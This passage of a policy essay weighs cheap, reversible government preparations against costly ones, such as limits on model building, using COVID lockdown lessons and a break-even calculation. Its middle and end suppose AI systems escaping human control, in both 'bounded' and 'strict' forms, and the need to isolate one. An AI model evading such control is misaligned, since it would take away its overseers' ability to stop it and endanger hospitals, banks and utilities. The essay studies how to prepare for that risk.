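Lockdowns were a response, and better preparation might have made them shorter or unnecessary. NEN's *COVID verdict* summarises Hallett's second report, which found that a lockdown became unavoidable only because governments had failed to act promptly and effectively. She also concluded that better preparation would have spared the country some of the financial, economic and human harm. People who think the lockdowns did more harm than good will not accept all of this, but they have as much reason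 as anyone to want a government with other options. The same may apply to AI. If officials have no tested way to isolate one AI system, they might have to disconnect a whole data centre, cutting off every hospital and bank that relies on it.

For the rest, governments can start with measures that are cheap, easy to reverse or useful in many emergencies. Examples include exercises, contact lists, manual controls for water pumps, and a near-miss reporting rule that expires after three years unless parliament renews it. By the earlier break-even calculation, a £1 million exercise that cut the risk of a £300 billion loss by 1% would pay for itself if the annual chance of that loss were about 0.03%. Barker reports that on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyberattacks. A second account costs a household almost nothing and would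 help just as much if an ordinary software fault stopped a bank's payments.

This answer works less well for the measures that matter most in the worst cases. A second bank account or a manual pump limits the damage from a bounded loss of control but does nothing about a strict one. Preventing a strict loss of control might require limits on which models companies may build, which would be expensive and could prove unnecessary. Governments would have to justify such limits by the size and likelihood of the danger, and the estimates of likelihood are poor.

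Measures meant to be reversible can also be hard to undo, because governments often renew temporary powers, and a reporting rule creates an office whose staff will want to keep it. Waiting can be hard to reverse too. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of AI in American infrastructure, argues that safeguards need to come before power and water companies have built AI into their core operations, because changing course later could be prohibitively expensive. It points out that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. If a utility puts off the decision about manual controls for ten years, it may have no staff left who know how to run the plant by hand.
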